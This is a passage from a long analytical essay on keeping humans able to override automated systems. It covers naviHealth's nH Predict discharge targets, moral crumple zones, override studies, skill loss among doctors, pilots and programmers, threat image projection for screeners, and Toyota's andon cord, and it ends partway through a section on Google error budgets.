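The 26% isn't directly comparable to Google's 12%, because one covers research and the other covers code changes, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models. The companies may also want to give different impressions. Google was arguing that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, while Anthropic's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

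Outsiders can't yet settle the matter. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, got unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Even the people who saw it could interpret much of it in several ways.

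## What happens to staff who overrule an algorithm

Programmers rarely risk anything by rejecting an agent's plan. But former employees of naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, say staff could lose their jobs for disagreeing with an algorithm's predictions too often. The company denies this, and patients' families are suing over its use of the predictions.

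### nH Predict and the 1% target

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Tens of millions of them get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After an operation or a stroke, many patients spend a few weeks recovering in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long it will pay for the stay.

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters details such as the diagnosis, the patient's age and how well they can feed themselves. The program finds similar patients in a database of about six million and predicts the length of stay, the discharge date and the help the patient will need afterwards.

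Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program in a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. One of their cases was an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom nH Predict estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her the money.

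Ross and Herman also obtained internal documents showing that in 2022, naviHealth expected case managers (another name for care coordinators) to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total.

That leaves very little room for bad luck. Suppose that a case manager has 27 patients, as one of those interviewed did, and that the program predicts 17 days for each. The target allows about 4.6 days beyond the predicted 459. Suppose also that the predictions are right on average, but that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). The total then has a standard deviation of

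8 × √27 ≈ 42 days

so a case manager whose patients all stay exactly as long as they should would still miss the target about 46% of the time. Across a whole company, such differences mostly cancel out. A 1% target is therefore a reasonable check on the program but a poor way to judge one employee.

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look into the reasons. But Ross and Herman found the target in a document listing an individual case manager's goals. Former employees told them that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if the extra days were justified. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target may not have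 been the only reason she was fired.

Other employees had complained in 2021 that physicians were overturning their recommendations to extend care, in some cases for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees found the program helpful and objected only to how managers used it.

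### The company's account and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the company, nH Predict helps people plan for a patient's discharge and helps care coordinators schedule their reviews. Coordinators may approve more care, but only a medical director, who is a physician, may deny it, after reviewing the individual case and without relying on the program. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

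On this account, a coordinator who disagrees with the prediction has formal authority to override it by approving a longer stay. Former case managers instead said they asked for extensions and were usually refused. Even if the company is right about who can approve a longer stay, a coordinator who expects trouble for using that authority can't use it in practice. The program could also influence decisions it doesn't make, because a review scheduled for the predicted discharge date leads reviewers to consider stopping payment on that date.

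The family of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91, sued UnitedHealth along with other plaintiffs in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court must decide whether the company kept that promise, not what human review the law should require.

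The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. These could show whether staff were penalized for deviating from the nH Predict algorithm's predictions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but not the source code.

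The main claims now stand as follows:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| naviHealth set a target of under 1% for 2023 | Internal documents record it, and a spokesperson acknowledged it |
| Managers punished staff who missed it | Former employees allege this, and the company says it never judged staff on this measure alone |
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of physicians | The plaintiffs allege this, the company denies it, and the court has left it open |
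| UnitedHealth denied post-acute care more often after it began using naviHealth | A Senate investigation found that the denial rate more than doubled |

The Senate finding is about requests for approval in advance, so it is weak evidence on whether the program cut existing stays short.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of December to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and put the expected trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that the judge asked both sides to propose later deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth amend its defence. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the company wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which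 limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs want part of their premiums back, arguing that insurance is worth less if a program replaces the promised human review.

### Who takes the blame

UnitedHealth's defence places responsibility for every denial on a medical director. If those physicians made the decisions, much of the responsibility is theirs. But if they had little practical freedom to disagree, they could become like the people described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), who take the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, while the system's reputation survives. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

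Elish's examples include a bad override at Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident behind Perrow's theory. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. Their action made the accident much worse, but other people had designed the control room and put off repairs to a filter that kept clogging.

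The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder test of Elish's idea, because here the operator failed to intervene. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip.

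The Uber test driver was able to intervene. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators found an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice and avoid Herzberg, a short time but probably enough to brake or swerve.

But Uber had made the operator's failure more likely and more dangerous. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's automatic braking was off. According to the NTSB, Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash. Given the experiments on monitoring, Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching a car that usually drove itself well.

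Visual Expert, a site run by a specialist in human perception, objects that the NTSB accepted all this and still named the operator as the probable cause. Prosecutors divided the blame more sharply. They decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Elish's idea therefore describes how blame was distributed better than it describes how much control the operator had. The operator could have prevented the death and deserved some of the blame, but she took nearly all of the criminal blame for a failure that Uber had helped to cause.

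The two accidents show that people may blame an operator for overriding the machine or for failing to override it. If a manager tracks how often operators disagree with the machine, but not how often they wrongly agree with it, operators can easily reduce their risk of blame by following the machine.

### When overrides make things worse

Employers have good reasons to restrict overrides. In naviHealth's business, nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients are better off at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A coordinator who extended every stay out of kindness would waste money and sometimes harm the patient. The best evidence on overrides comes from less sensitive decisions, where researchers could compare results.

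*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), but managers could still choose whom to hire. After the firms began using the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs that people often leave within months.

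The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. If managers were using valuable information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better employees. But when managers had similar applicants, the ones who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers also compared yellow applicants hired as exceptions with the green applicants who were passed over for them but hired later. The green applicants stayed longer. Managers were apparently often mistaken or biased, though some exceptions may well have been right.

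The researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter employment in return for better work, which might have been a reasonable trade. They checked this using output per hour where they had the data. However, their result applies to routine jobs, where a test may measure most of what matters.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. Software made the retailer's stocking decisions, but its merchants, who managed the product lines, could overrule it. The experiment compared profits with and without this power. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

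But overrides increased profits on newer parts, whose sales were still growing, and reduced them on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software had little sales history for newer parts, while merchants could draw on other knowledge of the market. For older parts, the history already contained most of what the merchants knew.

An average loss can therefore hide a useful kind of override. Suppose that growing products bring in 20% of a firm's profit and that overrides raise this by 10%, while they cut the profit on everything else by 10%. The overall effect is

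0.2 × 10% − 0.8 × 10% = −6%

A ban would recover the 6%, but letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products would leave the firm 2% better off than a ban. (These figures are invented.)

These two studies make a strong case for restricting some overrides. They don't support naviHealth's target, because the researchers judged decisions by results, such as how long employees stayed or how much profit a part made, while the target measured only whether patients left when the program predicted. naviHealth couldn't point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. The program also bases its predictions on how long earlier patients stayed, which depends partly on what they could afford and whether they had help at home. If staff work to make each discharge match the prediction, the match is weak evidence that the prediction was right.

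### Control that wins acceptance

People can also be too reluctant to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often prefer their own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate, and called this algorithm aversion. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it.

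Participants predicted how well school students had done on a standardised test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, almost three-quarters chose it. In a second experiment, nearly as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten. Participants evidently wanted some control over the forecasts, but didn't much mind how little.

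In the experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts did better on average, mainly because more of them used the model. If the firms in the hiring study let managers move applicants slightly up or down the list, the managers might accept the test more readily and make fewer bad exceptions.

But the same result makes staff's acceptance of an algorithm a poor measure of their authority over it. Staff who can adjust its output by only two points can reduce a 17.5-point error to 15.5 at best. If an employer allows adjustments mainly to make staff comfortable, staff may feel in charge of a decision they can barely change, and then take the blame when it goes wrong. To find out whether staff can correct serious mistakes, an employer has to check whether the permitted adjustment is as large as those mistakes.

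### How to score an override

It is often unfair to judge overrides by comparing their outcomes with those of cases where staff followed the advice. Staff tend to overrule advice in unusual cases, which are more likely to go badly whatever anyone does.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Ordinary cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 |
| What staff did | Followed the advice | Overruled it |
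| Went badly | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Would have gone badly with the advice | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) |

The overrides prevented 20 bad results. But a manager who saw only the third row might ban them, because overruled cases went badly four times as often as the others. Nobody observes the 40% in the last row, so the manager can't see that the overrides helped.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the well-known claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the lawsuit. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. As with the YouTube appeals, the appealed cases are not a random sample, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, though it could still be much too high.

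For low-stakes decisions, an organisation can estimate the effect of overrides by experiment. It approves a random half of staff requests to overrule the advice and follows the advice in the rest. The two groups of cases are equally difficult on average, so any difference in results shows what the overrides achieved. A parts retailer can reasonably do this, but an insurer can't decently refuse care at random to patients whose nurses think they need it. The insurer could instead give extra days of care to a random few patients who are due to leave and see whether they recover better.

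Another approach is to assign cases to staff at random and compare those who overrule often with those who rarely do, much as the hiring study compared managers who had similar applicants. This is less conclusive than an experiment on the overrides themselves, because a nurse who often disagrees with the program may also be better at the rest of the job. Blind review by a second expert, which a platform could also use to check its automatic removals, would work too.

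All of these methods need many cases. In the example, granting a random half of the 100 requests would produce 50 overrides, about 10 of which would go badly, and 50 refusals, about 20 of which would go badly. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 18 points either way. An employee who overrules the advice five times a year will never produce enough data for a fair personal score.

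It therefore makes more sense to score overrides by type, such as those on new products, and restrict the types that reliably do harm. When reviewing an individual employee's override, a manager can ask whether the reasons were sound given what the employee knew at the time. Some factories go further and protect workers who stop production over a false alarm.

The organisation should also review a sample of cases in which employees followed the program's advice, in the same way. If it investigates only overrides, employees have to explain the times they wrongly overruled the program but never hear about the times they wrongly followed it.

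## Keeping the skill and attention to take over

An employer that stops punishing overrides may still have nobody able to make a good one. Bainbridge expected operators to lose the ability to take over from a machine that normally does the work. Researchers have since tested this in doctors, pilots and programmers, with mixed results.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Doctors there then worked with the tool on some days and without it on others. The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found at least one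 adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off, which would be a loss of attention more than of skill.

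Another possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for referral. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, less often than they had without it in the autumn. They may have become careless with the tool on as well, but we would also expect a lower rate if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

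The drop was largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, so an unusually good autumn there may explain part of it. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only this one study. A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

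| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The experienced doctors' results also barely changed, though a fall of about five points is within the margin of error. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding smaller growths.

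The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, and may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the lapse disappears once the tool has gone. That is reassuring about doctors' skill but less so about their ability to take over, because a doctor whose tool breaks down mid-morning is in the same position as the Polish doctors, with no time to get used to working without it.

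### What pilots forget

Pilots can lose more skills, because automation does several parts of their job. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

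The pilots still handled the aircraft well. On arrival at the airport, with the autopilot and its guidance off, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and strayed from the assigned speed seven times, compared with four times on autopilot.

They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally follows the route, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a navigation error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

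The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot said that something was wrong. But 12 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Most pilots could therefore tell that they needed to step in, but they had trouble judging what to do.

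Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' reports of thorough early training. But their result fits a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their memory for procedures.

During the simulated flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but some pilots may just be less attentive, with or without automation.

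These pilots mostly practised the skill that lasts best. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but only two also switched off the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. None ever practised navigating without the computer.

Aviation authorities now encourage more manual flying. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights. This advice is not binding, though US rules do require training in manual flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also seeks a balance between automation and manual skill. Its recommendations, in *SIB 2013-05R1*, aren't mandatory either, and refer airlines to the FAA document for details.

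According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, a working group of the UN's civil aviation body found many pilots deficient even in basic hand-flying. The pilots in the simulator experiment may have done better because they had learned to fly by hand very thoroughly, and Casner and colleagues warned that their results might not hold if airlines changed that early training.

### Programmers who learn with AI

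Programmers' early training is already changing, because many now learn new skills with AI help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

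The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the chatbot.

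The results depended heavily on how people used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
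| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who asks how the code works may be a keener learner who would have scored well anyway. The overall difference is more reliable because the trial assigned access to the AI at random. Tamkin works for Anthropic, so the finding also goes against his employer's interest. But the trial measured what people failed to learn in about half an hour, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

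Shen and Tamkin's participants used a chatbot, and the two researchers expected agents to do more harm because agents require less thought from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a simple web game, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse once the comparison accounted for the better code they had started with.

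With the agent, beginners also handed in code as accurate as more skilled students' code, but they understood it less well. An employer who looks only at finished work therefore can't tell who could take over.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but mostly agrees. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except among programmers linked to elite contest teams. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. This doesn't show they could still find and fix bugs alone, since the AI may be doing much of the finding.

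### Fake weapons in real luggage

Skill is useless to an operator who isn't paying attention when the fault appears. Airport screeners look at X-ray images of luggage for hours and almost never see a bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Most airports worldwide therefore use threat image projection, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, explain. The system works like this:

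1. Software occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, without knowing whether the image contains a fake.
3. The system immediately tells the screener if they have caught or missed a fake.
4. It records the result, which supervisors use to monitor performance.

The fakes make weapons less rare, and they give screeners feedback that they would otherwise hardly ever get.

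The fakes have to look real, however. Screeners rated about one in six as visibly artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The share was about 7% for images of bags, but about 45% for images of loose items such as shoes and keys. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 professional screeners examine 600 of the images, the screeners spotted fakes at odd angles more easily. The researchers estimated that without this clue, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners therefore mostly find the fakes by searching properly.

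The method measures screeners' performance fairly well. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, a study of such data found that performance fell after only ten minutes when screeners were busy. However, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* warns that it takes many images to judge one person. If a screener misses 12% of fakes in the long run, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way with a sample of 50 fakes, and about two with 1,000.

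There is less evidence that planted images help screeners catch real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method should still be effective because artificial-looking images are uncommon and matter little, but they did not compare screeners who see planted images with screeners who don't. The argument from rarity and feedback is sound, and people in the laboratory also watched a program more closely when its reliability kept changing, so a benefit is likely, but its size is unknown.

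Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would damage operators' trust in their equipment. This is a serious worry in a control room, where an operator who has met ten fake pump failures may hesitate over a real one. It probably matters less for screeners, because they learn at once which weapons were fake and don't need to decide whether a bomb is real before they stop the bag.

### Practice, simulators and planted tests compared

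| | Main cost | Evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on practice | Some work without the machine's help | Good for learning a skill, indirect for keeping one | Rare emergencies, and work too fast for people |
| Simulation | Equipment and time off the job | Good for trained tasks, weak for unfamiliar failures | People expect something to go wrong |
| Planted tests | Interruptions and realistic fakes | Good for measuring attention, indirect for improving it | They don't exercise taking over |

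The risk to patients from hands-on practice depends on who is practising. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so 100 practice examinations without AI would leave about eight patients with an undetected polyp. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so practising without it would do their patients no measurable harm. Beginners have the most to learn from working without AI, but their patients also face the most risk when they do. A hospital could reduce that risk by having a beginner search first without the tool and then check the same patient with it, though the examination would take longer.

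Another problem is that people avoid practice. In an early pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. An employer that wants programmers to practise unaided will probably have to switch the AI off.

Practice on normal flights also doesn't prepare pilots for a blocked airspeed sensor. A simulator can reproduce one safely, but the 747 pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures. If so, varying the failures should help more than buying a more realistic simulator. Cheaper devices may be enough for practising navigation and diagnosis, the skills that fade fastest. New EU rules assess training devices by what each can do instead of by fixed types (AIN,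 2026). AFM's *EASA Introduces Capability-Based FSTD Qualification Framework in 2026* notes that this may let airlines use simpler devices for more tasks.

Even a varied simulation tests attention poorly, because everyone in it is waiting for a failure. Tyler Capital's staff knew that their simulated market panic was a rehearsal, for instance. Planted tests avoid this by arriving during ordinary work, and they take little time. If a screener sees 200 images an hour, one in 50 contains a fake, and each fake takes an extra ten seconds, the tests use up 40 seconds of the hour. (These numbers are invented.)

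But planted tests are safe only if missing one does no harm. That is easy to arrange for an AI agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did in its study of testers. In an aircraft or a chemical plant, a planted fault could cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so the test has to be run in a simulator.

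## Workplaces that give maintainers the power to stop

An operator with the skill and attention to catch a fault may still let it pass if stopping the system is expensive or likely to annoy a manager. Some organisations try to remove that obstacle by letting people whose work is mostly upkeep halt the system, even if they have little say over what it is for. Toyota, Google and Wikipedia have each made this work to some extent. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had similar authority, but nobody used it in time to prevent an explosion that killed eleven people.

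### Toyota's andon cord

A rope runs above the workers' heads along a Toyota assembly line. Any worker who sees a defect, runs short of parts or falls behind can pull it. Its name, the andon cord, comes from a Japanese word for a paper lantern, because a pull lights a lamp. Toyota's 1992 booklet on its production system, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), and an interview with the Toyota scholar Jeffrey Liker in Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) describe what follows:

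1. The lamp shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving.
2. A team leader comes to the station. This is an experienced worker with training in problem solving, not a manager.
3. If the leader thinks they can fix or contain the problem, they pull the cord again, which cancels the stop.
4. Otherwise the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where workers finish one complete job.

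Suppose a job takes 60 seconds and the worker pulls the cord after 20. The leader then has 40 seconds to act, and if nobody does, the line stops. This reverses the usual veto window, in which the machine goes ahead unless someone objects.

The worker therefore has less power than people often suppose. Toyota UK's *Andon* says every employee may stop the line, but the company told a reader who asked about this that a pull first alerts the team leader. The pull starts a countdown that someone else can cancel, but only after coming to look.

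Toyota records the pulls, and at the end of the shift the leader checks which stations had the most and works on the causes. If the leader can't solve a problem within about five days, it goes to the group leader, the lowest level of management. Liker adds that a more senior manager who wants to know about a pull should ask the group leader, because questioning the worker directly would undermine the people in between.

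The company bears most of the cost of letting workers stop the line. Liker describes a group of 20 to 25 workers with four team leaders, two of whom are off the line at any time to answer calls. Stops also reduce production. For *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, Adler (1992) interviewed a manager at NUMMI, a California plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together. The manager estimated that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. That is about 6% of an eight-hour shift, or some 30 cars if the line builds one a minute.

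But letting defects through is expensive too. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts in 2024 that too many of its American vehicles needed repairs after assembly. He said that when the backlog got bad enough, the company had to stop the main plant to clear it.

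### How often workers pull the cord

The best-known comparison, from a 2007 BBC report, is between Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, that had installed the same andon cord. Mark Graban, a former General Motors engineer, discusses the report in Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* gives a much higher figure for Georgetown, taken from the plant's virtual tour. The NUMMI manager also estimated how often workers pulled the cord on his final assembly line.

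| Plant | Reported pulls | In a five-day week |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Georgetown, BBC | 2,000 a week | 2,000 |
| Toyota Georgetown, virtual tour | 5,000 a day | 25,000 |
| NUMMI, final assembly | About 100 a day | About 500 |
| Ford Dearborn, BBC | 2 a week | 2 |

One of the Georgetown figures is more than twelve times the other. They may come from different years, or one may include every call for help and the other only some. Even the lower figure is a thousand times Ford's.

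A plant with fewer faults needs fewer pulls, and NUMMI's managers took a gradual fall in the count as a sign of progress. But a new plant normally has plenty of problems, so two pulls a week almost certainly meant that workers were letting them pass or dealing with them some other way.

The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Liker, who visited the plant around its opening, thinks that explanation is superficial. Ford had taken advice from former Toyota staff, created a team leader role and spent eight to ten months training people. Weeks before production began, layoffs at neighbouring plants allowed workers with more seniority to claim the trained workers' jobs. The launch went badly. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without team leaders. Kentucky did better, and Ford concluded that the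 team leader role didn't work.

That was a poor test, since Dearborn had lost the people it had trained. Liker believes the original plan would have succeeded but admits he can't prove it. It is unclear whether Ford has improved since. Former employees told Graban that its culture got better after 2006 and then got worse again, but almost all of them had left by 2008, so they knew much of this second-hand.

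Pulling the cord does little unless a team leader is free to respond. In an anonymous online review from 2019, a logistics worker at a truck plant owned by Hino, then a Toyota subsidiary, complained that team leaders were usually filling in for missing staff and couldn't step in to help. This is only one review, but any employer that relies on responders to cover for missing staff will have the same problem.

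### Fear of pulling

Pulling the cord also singles out the worker by lighting up their station number on a board everyone can see, while a worker who lets a defect through may never hear of it again. Fujio Cho, the first president of Toyota's Georgetown plant, told Liker that his biggest surprise in America was that workers were afraid to pull the cord. He went to the shop floor every day to assure them that they wouldn't get into trouble.

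Toyota also described stopping as a duty. John Shook, who helped train NUMMI's staff, recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture* that General Motors colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. An obligation gives workers some protection when they stop the line, since they are following instructions, but it can also be used against them if they don't.

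*Management by Stress* (Slaughter, 1990) describes a worker at a Mazda plant in Michigan who had pulled the cord several times in one day. The next day, managers watched her while a video camera recorded her work. She fell further behind, went past the end of her station, fell off a platform and injured her ankle. Managers told her it was her own fault for not pulling the cord. At a General Motors plant in Van Nuys, California, workers learned in training that they could and should stop the line. When they did, the plant manager wrote to them that too many stops were putting production behind schedule.

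Slaughter, who wrote for a labour magazine, opposed the whole system, and the Mazda story comes from a colleague of the injured worker. But supporters of the system also report such pressure. A union critic at NUMMI told Adler that group leaders rushed over to restart the line, sometimes without asking why it had stopped. Adler's later interviews suggested this was temporary.

Slaughter objects more broadly that managers use the cord to find out how hard they can push workers. If the workers at a station never call for help, managers can speed up the line or take a worker away. A worker may then have the authority to report a fault but no say over the pace that causes it. This position is close to a caretaker's, though most caretakers have less power.

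### Google's error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running, while other teams develop new features. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company judges developers largely by how quickly they produce features and reliability engineers by how well the service stays up. So developers want to release changes, and reliability engineers have reason to resist them. If the two sides simply bargain over each release, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

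An error budget settles much of this in advance. The company sets a reliability target below 100%, and the gap between the target and perfection is the amount of failure it will accept. For a target of 99.9% over 30 days:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

43,200 × 0.1% ≈ 43 minutes of downtime

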